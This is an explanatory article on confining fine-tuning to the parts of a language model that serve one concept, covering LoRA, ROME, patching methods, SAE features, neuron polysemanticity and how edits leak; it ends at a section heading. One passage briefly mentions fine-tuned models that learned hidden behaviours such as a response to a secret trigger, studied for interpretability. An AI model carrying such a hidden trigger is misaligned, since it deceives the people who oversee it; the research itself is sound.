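# Confining fine-tuning to the parts of a model that serve one concept, and how such edits leak into other behaviour

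## What does it mean to confine fine-tuning to a concept?

Fine-tuning further trains a model that already has general abilities, using a smaller set of examples, to change some of its behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model. Confined fine-tuning can change only the part that seems to serve one concept, such as a person, a language or a skill. The aim is for the model to learn the intended change and otherwise stay the same.

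Suppose a developer wants to change how a model treats one man and nothing else. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested a case like this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used several methods to teach GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the deliberately false statement that the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on the statement, with only one layer of the model allowed to change. This worked for Curie, but it also changed the model's description of Robert Millikan, another physicist, who had nothing to do with the edit. GPT-2 XL had wrongly called him an astronomer before the edit, and afterwards it gave his field as "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind".

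### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, as nearly all current language models are. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes two contributions and adds them back in:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) comes from attention and m(l) from the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one through several heads that work in parallel. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Every layer adds to the same stream, so later layers can read what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

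Each layer of the model computes with matrices of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Gradient fine-tuning repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would make the desired text more probable, then moves the weights a little in that direction. This takes the weights from their starting values Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. Every form of confinement restricts the total change ΔΦ, which in full fine-tuning has as many entries as the model has weights.

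A restriction in very wide use is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number. For an input x, the adapter adds BAx to the output. A determines which inputs the adapter responds to (its read side), and B determines which directions it writes into (its write side). B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) put rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, which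 added 8.9 million trainable numbers, under 0.1% of the total.

Fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's retention (how well its earlier abilities survive) even when it trains relatively few parameters. In *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on instruction-following data with a LoRA adapter equal to about 4% of the model's parameters. The model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.5% to 27.6%.

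A circuit is a subgraph of attention heads, MLP layers and their connections that carries out a given behaviour. The textbook example is induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. In the model Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies a head in layer 3 that attends to the previous token and a head in layer 4 that copies "B". In every model in that study, an induction circuit of three to six heads was causally necessary, meaning that disabling those heads impaired induction. Findings about circuits do not carry over directly from one model to another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, on the task of identifying who received something in a sentence, models differ in which heads matter and even in the type of attention pattern that carries the signal.

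The other idea is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. If so, no single coordinate of the residual stream belongs to one feature. To pull the features apart, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained map that expresses an activation (the stream's value at some point) as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAEs that Prasanth K used for Gemma-2-9B have 16,384 directions for a stream of 3,584 dimensions. People label a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so a "concept" in this sense depends partly on how people interpret those examples.

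### Three meanings of "concept region"

There is no established technical term for the part of a model that serves a concept. "Concept region" is a convenient name, but the terms used in papers are localised or selective fine-tuning, circuit-targeted fine-tuning, and subspace-constrained LoRA, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) classes much of this work as "targeted optimization". The differences between these terms matter because the region may be a set of components, a set of individual weights or a subspace of directions. A scoped update is a fine-tuning change confined to any of these, either strictly or by a penalty.

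Fine-tuning can be confined to **a subgraph of components** by training some heads, MLP blocks or layers and freezing the rest. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, first looks for a circuit of attention heads that drive the task. It then trains only those heads and the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the stream before other components use it. Together these make up about 2.4% of the weights in its two Llama models. LayerNorm also affects the unselected heads, so the update is slightly wider than the circuit. A coarser version trains whole layers. To correct models that answer in the wrong language, *LinguaMap* (2026) typically trains only the last few layers, where the output language takes shape. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) selects heads and MLP blocks in much the same way, but to save computation rather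 than to contain the update.

The region can be **a set of individual weights**, defined by a mask γ with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not. Every training step multiplies the gradient by γ, so the weights marked 0 stay fixed. The chosen weights can be scattered across every layer and need not form a unit that a person could recognise. Any mask limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, which is why *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares its circuit-derived masks with random masks of equal size.

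**A subspace of directions.** Any weight in a matrix may now change, but the change can affect the residual stream only along certain directions. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) gives the strict form. It fixes a matrix U whose columns are the permitted directions and lets the adapter add UCAh to the stream, where h is the current activation, A reads from h and C mixes the result. The adapter's output is always a combination of the columns of U, whatever values A and C take.

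Kowsar and colleagues use a softer version with named concepts. They pick the SAE directions that most affect the loss on the new task (256 of them for Llama-3.1-8B), build U from those, and penalise the size of (I − UUᵀ)BA, the part of the update that writes outside those directions. Other methods define the subspace by what the update must avoid. *OPLoRA* (2025) stops the update from writing to the dominant output directions of the original weight matrix, on the assumption that general knowledge depends on them. *SC-LoRA* (2025) chooses a subspace that favours the new task over the knowledge to be kept, but uses it only to set the adapter's starting values.

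Confining an update to a subspace is different from confining it to a set of weights. In a residual stream with two dimensions, for example, a concept might lie along the diagonal between them. An update confined to that diagonal changes the weights for both dimensions by equal amounts. A mask that allows this update has to leave the weights for both dimensions trainable, so it also allows updates off the diagonal. Reports that an update touched "2% of the parameters" and that it stayed "within the concept's subspace" therefore describe different properties of the update.

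### Local weights and local behaviour

Two claims in this field are easy to confuse. The first is that the update changed only the targeted part of the model's weights. If the method freezes the other weights, this is true by construction, and anyone can verify it by subtracting the old weights from the new. The second is that the model's behaviour changed only on the target, and supporting this claim requires tests on other inputs.

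The Curie edit met the first condition and failed the second. The layer that changed also processes sentences about Millikan. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL and measured how often the model still preferred the original answer on prompts about similar subjects. One-layer fine-tuning cut that share from 78.1% to 40.4%. On a second benchmark, which tested randomly drawn unrelated facts, the same kind of fine-tuning lowered accuracy only from 24.2% to 23.2%. Testing on a broad sample can therefore miss damage to subjects similar to the target.

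A wider weight change can also produce better-contained behaviour. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B rules of the form "in this situation, respond in that way". With adapters in all layers, the model correctly left the rule unapplied in 89.6% of the cases where it did not belong. With adapters in only the middle layers, the figure was 85.8%, and with adapters in only the late layers it was 21.6 points lower still.

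Leakage is a change in behaviour or internal activity outside the target, caused by a scoped update. Interference is the measured effect of an update for concept A on a particular concept B. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some leakage is unavoidable, because the same weights carry several features and no subset of those weights isolates one capability. This result holds within the paper's own geometric model and does not establish how large the leakage is in practice.

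The effects of even a tiny edit can be measured directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the researchers changed by hand the write direction of a single rank-one piece of an MLP matrix, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They then compared the original and edited models' predictions on the 20 tokens either side of each spot where the piece matters, and on tokens throughout the dataset where it does not.

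### What a scoped update has to achieve

A scoped update has to teach the model the target, extend to new cases of it, and leave everything else unchanged. Model-editing research has long scored these separately, as efficacy, generalisation and specificity. The results of Meng and colleagues on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J show why a single score would be misleading. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the answer it should give after the edit.

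| Method | The edited statement | Paraphrases of it | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME (a rank-one edit) | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

All three methods succeed on the edited statement itself, but after plain fine-tuning the model gives the new answer for nearly everyone. The cap protects the neighbours, but the model no longer reliably recognises the new fact when it is reworded.

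Ramnauth and Scassellati call their versions acquisition, transfer and boundedness, but divide them differently. They count paraphrases as part of acquisition and reserve transfer for new cases that go beyond the training pattern, so a good generalisation score in an editing paper would not count as transfer under their definition. Boundedness is how reliably the model avoids applying what it has learned where it should not. They test it with six prompts for each item the model has to learn, all superficially similar to the target.

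Boundedness is also a narrower requirement than leaving all other behaviour unchanged. A model might never apply a new rule outside its scope and still have become worse at arithmetic, which is a failure of retention. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave testing retention on unrelated benchmarks to future work. Their five models range from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most published evidence on scoped updates comes from open models of about that size or smaller. *LinguaMap* is an exception because it includes the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3-32B.

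### From factual editing to skill localisation

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022. They first looked for the internal states that matter when a model recalls a fact, by scrambling the subject's name and restoring single states until the right answer came back. MLP layers in the middle of the network stood out, at the last token of the name. The editing step treats the second matrix W of one such MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that reaches W when the model reads "Pierre Curie", and the value v is an output that makes the model continue with "medicine". The edit is

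W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the wanted output and the present one. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse turns the read direction away from the commonest of them, so that other stored associations move as little as possible. In LoRA's terms this is an adapter of rank one whose read side responds to Curie and whose write side supplies the new profession. A formula sets the weights, although finding v still takes some optimisation.

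Where a model holds a concept and where it is best to change that concept are separate questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the two are linked, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If the search locates a fact, editing should work best at the layers where the search gives a strong signal for it. They found almost no relation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the search result raised that to 94.8%. ROME still worked, but its success could no longer serve as evidence that facts are stored where the search had found them.

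Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, moved from single facts to skills such as judging the sentiment of a review. They began with a model, RoBERTa-base, that had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning, and asked how few of the changed weights it needed. Their method, grafting, builds a hybrid:

θ = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

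Weights inside the mask γ keep their fine-tuned values, and all others return to their pretrained values (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication). An optimiser searches for a small mask that preserves the skill. Keeping the fine-tuned values of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned performance. Selecting the weights that changed most during training worked much less well than selecting them with the optimiser.

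Grafting finds its region after training, whereas a scoped update needs one beforehand. Panigrahi and colleagues came closer to a scoped update by returning to the pretrained model and training only the weights in the mask. On a question-answering task, this reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for full fine-tuning. They also trained one model on eight tasks together and found that the tasks' regions barely overlapped. Grafting one region helped its own task and a few similar ones.

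The small regions, found in models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, were partly a product of that training method. Models trained on a single task with AdamW, a widely used alternative, had no small region that worked until the researchers added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Models trained with AdamW on many tasks at once showed localised skills without the penalty. The researchers speculate that having to do well on several tasks together leads a model to keep the skills separate.

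## How is the part of a model that serves a concept found?

To confine fine-tuning to one region of a model, researchers must find that region before fine-tuning begins. They score each part of the model by how much it matters to the concept and keep the highest-scoring parts. These parts can be attention heads, connections between components, sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions or single weights, and this choice largely determines the kind of region they find.

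### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a component by replacing its activation with one from a different prompt. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in the concept, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is located in the city of" (the corrupted prompt). They run the model on both and save every activation, then run the clean prompt again while overwriting one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the component carried information that the answer depended on.

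Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, write the effect of a component a as

ΔE(a) = f(A(x_c)) − f(A(x_r))

where A(x_c) and A(x_r) are its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts and f is a score for the model's output. A common choice for f is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one (a logit is a token's raw score, before the model turns the scores into probabilities). Patching every component gives a list of effects, and the researcher decides how large an effect must be for a component to join the region.

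Causal tracing, the search that Meng and colleagues used before designing ROME, copies a component's activation from a clean run into a damaged one to test whether that component is enough to restore the answer. Overwriting the activation in a clean run instead tests whether the model needs the component. The two tests can disagree when two components can each supply the answer, because the model may still answer correctly after one of them is overwritten.

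The choice of prompts also affects which components are found. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both ask for a city, so a swap between them will not reveal the components that recognise a question about cities. To find those, the corrupted prompt must ask for something else, such as the architect.

Patching is slow because every component needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so patching each head takes 1,024 runs for one pair of prompts. Mapping the connections between heads as well would require testing 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers.

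### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all those effects together, using gradients. For a connection from component u to a later component v, the score is

score(u→v) = (z_u(x_r) − z_u(x_c)) · ∂f/∂(input of v)

Here z_u is what u writes into the residual stream, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The first factor is how much u's output changes between the prompts, and the second is how strongly the final score responds to a change at v's input. Chen and colleagues note that attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the researcher scores.

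A small example with a two-dimensional stream shows the calculation. Let f be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", with a value of 3.5 on the clean prompt. Head u writes (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, a difference of (−1.5, 0.5). If the gradient at v's input is (0.4, −0.2), the score is

(−1.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.7

Corrupting this connection should therefore shrink the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" by about a fifth. The same head feeds another component, w, where the gradient is (0.05, 0.1), and that connection scores only −0.025. A cut-off of 0.1 (ignoring the sign) keeps the connection to v and drops the one to w, while a cut-off of 0.01 keeps both. The size of the resulting circuit therefore depends on the cut-off, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either value.

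The estimate relies on the model being linear between the two prompts, so it can be badly wrong. For example, f might rise one-for-one with a component's activation up to 1 and stay flat above that. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 1. The gradient on the clean run is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. Using the gradient from the corrupted run would give an estimate of 3. Running real patches on the top-scoring connections will catch overestimates, but it will miss connections whose effects were wrongly estimated as zero.

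### Scoring SAE features and weights

The same approach works for SAE directions. If feature i has activation a_i and direction d_i, its score is

score_i = a_i × (d_i · ∂L/∂h)

where L is the loss on text about the concept and h is the residual stream. Switching the feature off changes the loss by roughly −score_i, so a strongly negative score marks a feature that the model relies on for this text. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes a gradient-based method of this general kind for choosing which SAE features to change in Llama-3-8B. The output is a ranked list of directions, and the researcher picks how many to keep. Kowsar and colleagues' figure of 256 was a setting of this sort.

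Features come from a separately trained model, and any part of the activation that this model fails to reconstruct cannot enter the region. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate model by tracing circuits through MLP neurons. A neuron is one internal unit of an MLP that computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues report that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs.

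For individual weights, a common score is |θ × ∂L/∂θ|, which estimates how much the loss on the concept's text would change if the weight θ were set to zero. Some methods use only the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss responds to a small change in the weight. The two scores can rank weights differently. By gradient alone, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 30 times as high as a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1, but their products are almost the same, at 0.06 and 0.05. Neither score shows that a weight is specific to the concept, because some weights matter for nearly all text. Checking that requires computing the same score on unrelated text.

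| Method | What it outputs | What the researcher sets by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | An effect for each head, MLP or layer | The pair of prompts and the smallest effect that counts |
| Edge attribution patching | A circuit of scored connections | The pair of prompts and the cut-off score |
| Attribution on SAE features | A ranked list of directions, which span a subspace | The SAE and the number of directions |
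| Weight sensitivity | A mask over individual weights | The text for the loss and the share of weights |

The choice of threshold can greatly change the size of the region found, as *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows. Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and compared the model before and after to find the features involved. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLP layers. Over 500 edits, features that became active only after the edit made up 94.4% of the edited model's graph, far too many to be a region for the new fact. Friedman and Song then measured how much activations moved on prompts about neighbouring facts, which the edit should not have affected, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those movements. Only 14.0% of the graph passed. A different percentile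 would have produced a region of a different size.

### How a region gets its name

When a search starts from prompts about Paris, the part of the model it finds can be labelled "Paris" from the start, but a neuron or an SAE feature has no label until someone looks at what activates it. Researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron or feature most strongly, and have a person or another language model write a short description of what those passages share.

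Some automatic labels do not describe any one thing. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a Qwen3-32B feature labelled "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". Other labels are coherent but incomplete, because they are based only on what the neuron responds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automatic label does not mention John. In LoRA's terms, the label covers only the read side, although the write side is what affects the rest of the model.

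A label can also be too narrow because it misses something the neuron does only rarely. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes. Training that neuron to change what a model writes about Colorado might also change what it writes about storms, which someone relying on the label would not expect. Whether researchers find such a second use depends on the text they test the neuron on. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes testing descriptions on material far from ordinary documents, including gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

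Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model could separate passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the description "American states" would probably also pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers disabled the neuron and substituted these predictions for its real values. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair.

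### Testing the region by removing it

To check that a region matters for a concept, researchers ablate it. They disable its parts, usually by setting their activations to zero or to an average value, and measure how much worse the model does on the concept. Disabling 5% of almost any model will do some harm, so the standard control is to disable a random set of parts of equal size. If the region serves the concept, disabling it should reduce performance on the concept much more than disabling the random set does. It should also harm other abilities no more than the random set does, which rules out regions that every task depends on.

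Random sets of features are easy to beat, so Friedman and Song also used stronger comparisons. They altered all the features that their method ranked highest at once in the unedited model, to see whether this reproduced the edit. They then did the same with equal numbers of features chosen at random, by activation, or by overall influence on the answer. Across 24 edits, their top 5% of features raised the new answer by 9.98 logits, compared with 5.90 for the features ranked by influence. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally (42.4 and 41.3 logits). With the floor applied, ranking by influence did better, at 35.3 against 24.8. Both selections beat random sets, so a comparison with random sets alone would not have shown that the more elaborate method improved on ranking by influence only in raising the new answer.

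Testing features in groups matters because ablating a single feature rarely changes the answer much. Models often split one concept across several features, so ablating them one at a time can make each one look unimportant.

### Do single neurons stand for single concepts?

Regions are much harder to find because a single neuron can serve several concepts. If each neuron served only one, a region could be a list of neurons, with no SAE needed. The standard evidence that neurons can serve several concepts came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most came to explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic without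 superposition, when features lie at right angles to each other but not along the neuron axes.

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature that links them.

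For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He explains the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role expands from its first use. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

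The main criticism of the essay is that it defines a single meaning too loosely. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made this criticism and said that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. An ingenious observer can find a common theme in many mixed lists, so a count of neurons with "one job" partly reflects the observer's standard. An earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. He now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model had not changed, so the rise must be due entirely to better tools and a different criterion.

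Other critics doubt that the claim reaches far, even if it is true. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

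Goodfire's technical paper, by Tigges and colleagues, followed on 10 November with a more careful claim. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one use or one that far outweighed the others, but some were truly polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same loss budget to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

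For confining fine-tuning, the number of neurons a concept uses matters more than whether those neurons also serve unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata's side. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. If that is typical, the region for one physicist would consist largely of neurons that also serve other physicists, so it would not be separable even if none of its neurons served unrelated concepts.

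### Does a good map show where to edit?

Even an accurate map of which parts of a model serve a concept may not show where to edit the model. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results are almost no help in predicting where editing will work. They based this on tests of ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and methods that change several neighbouring layers together.

They then considered whether the editing task was the wrong match for tracing. Replacing a fact with a false one is not the reverse of restoring a scrambled one, so they tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success on only one of them, making the model give the correct answer even when the subject was scrambled. That task is very close to what tracing measures, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

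A likely explanation is that all layers write into the same residual stream, so an edit can override a fact from a layer that played little part in recalling it. Hase and colleagues tested only one way of locating facts, at the level of whole layers. They did not show that finer maps, such as sets of SAE directions, are equally unhelpful for choosing where to edit. Still, a strong causal trace at a layer is not a sufficient reason to edit that layer.

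Later work has looked more closely at what a map can miss. Chen and colleagues argue that the usual search comes too early, since it can find only mechanisms that the model already has. If the task is new, the search may freeze the very weights that the model needs in order to learn it. Their alternative is to predict the region. They briefly fine-tune the model on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and measure how each component's attribution score responds to the resulting change in weights, Δθ. They then extend the trend:

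ΔE_after ≈ ΔE_before + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

S is the gradient of the attribution score with respect to the weights, and K is how many times further the full training will go in the same direction. K isn't known in advance, so the method averages over ten randomly sampled values. The predicted regions reportedly guided fine-tuning of Mistral-7B better than regions located by existing methods. Because the method assumes that training roughly keeps its initial direction, it is least reliable when that direction changes.

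Friedman and Song found a related problem with transcoders trained before an edit. After they edited a fact, their transcoder accounted for much less of what the model did on prompts about that fact. Its replacement score, which measures this, fell by a median of about 0.3 on those prompts but hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts.

There is also evidence that a map of a model stays partly useful after fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. The models had learned hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger, and the researchers found that fine-tuning reused functions neurons already had from pretraining. A map of the original model should be more useful in cases like these than for the entirely new tasks that worry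 Chen and colleagues. The layers that change most during fine-tuning are often not the ones the behaviour depends on, so tracking those changes can't easily replace a map.

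## Does ordinary fine-tuning already stay local, and does the choice of layers matter?

Confining fine-tuning would be unnecessary if ordinary training already changed only the parts of a model that a new task needs. Studies that compared models before and after ordinary training did find concentrated changes, but one found them in connections, another in individual weights, and a third in a few write directions. These studies mostly measured performance on the trained task, so they provide more evidence about where an update falls than about what else it affects.

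### Circuits keep their components and change their connections

Earlier circuit studies, which used tasks that the models could already do, found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the models did badly. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning and 79.2% after full fine-tuning. They trained it on this and four other kinds of arithmetic problem, mostly with LoRA, and extracted a circuit from the original model and from each of ten checkpoints.

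To find the circuits, they used a variant of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the clean and corrupted activations. This reduces the error from relying on a single gradient. In the earlier example of a score that goes flat, where the true effect was 1, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.6 or 1.2, depending on which end they include, while a single gradient gives 0 or 3.

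Between checkpoints, connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate that components did. Both rates fell as training went on. The first layers hardly changed, and most of the new and lost connections were in the middle of the network. The pattern also held under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

The list of components changes less than the list of connections partly because of how they are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so the list of components is bound to be more stable. A component's weights may still change while it stays in the circuit, and training can change a connection's score by changing the component at either end. The finding is nevertheless encouraging for a concept region made of components, because a list drawn up before training should remain mostly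 right, and for longer than a list of connections would.

The circuits for different skills also overlapped. Of the 100 highest-scoring connections for addition and subtraction, 51 were also in the top 100 for multiplication and division. Wang and colleagues did not test whether training on one skill damaged the other, but confining an update to a circuit for addition would be a poor way to avoid changing multiplication.

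They used their maps to improve training instead. Their circuit-aware LoRA picks the five layers whose connections changed most and gives the adapters there a rank of 32, compared with 8 in the other layers. Over a range of arithmetic tasks, the average gain was 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of trainable parameters. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 92.2% on number sequences, but only from 95.5% to 96.0% on multiplication and division. When five random layers got the extra rank, accuracy on sequences was only 81.7%, so the choice of layers mattered and not just the extra rank. On most tasks the chosen layers also had a higher learning rate than the others, so some of the gain over standard LoRA may come from that.

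This method still puts an adapter in every layer, so it does not confine fine-tuning. It also requires a fine-tuned model to choose the layers, although this may be avoidable. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, the researchers merged the circuits for the two operations and used the merged circuit to choose the layers. Accuracy reached 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the circuit for the two-step task itself and 61.1% for standard LoRA.

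### Reinforcement learning changes few weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on supplied answers. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and in many versions the model writes those answers itself. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

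How much of a model changes appears to depend mainly on the training data. Learning an answer takes little change if the model already gives it a high probability. Supervised training on answers sampled from the model itself and filtered for quality left 91.2% of weights unchanged. Training on preferences between answers, which the researchers class as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Two common techniques for keeping a model close to its starting point made little difference.

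A weight counts as unchanged here if its values before and after fine-tuning differ by no more than 0.00001. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02. Some weights counted as unchanged may therefore have moved by amounts too small for the format to record.

The researchers then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. With two different training methods, the result was nearly identical to the fully trained model, with no weight differing by more than 0.0001. The model trained this way also scored slightly higher on mathematics problems, at 72.2% against 69.8%. Panigrahi and colleagues found something similar for skills in RoBERTa. Both approaches have the same practical drawback, because identifying which weights to train requires a completed training run.

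A more serious reason to doubt that these weights form a concept region is that many of them seem to change whatever the model is learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated training with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they changed the dataset, 67.1% of the weights in the smaller set of changed weights were also in the larger one, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. If the changed weights were specific to the content being taught, different content should reduce the overlap a great deal.

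Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread almost evenly over all the layers and matrices, except for the LayerNorm parameters, which barely changed. Wang and colleagues found little change in the first layers, but they tracked effects on the answer rather than counting changed weights. The two findings are compatible because a weight can change without much effect on the answer.

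The updates also had more than 99% of the maximum rank, so they would not fit inside a small subspace. Even an extremely sparse matrix can have full rank, for example if it has a single non-zero entry in each row and column. Rank also counts every direction equally, however small the change along it. Reinforcement learning therefore produces something closer to a weight mask than to a subspace, unlike LoRA.

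Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights may explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. Their tests compared the two trained models with each other, not with the model before training, so they did not measure how well earlier abilities were preserved.

### Adapters use few of their directions

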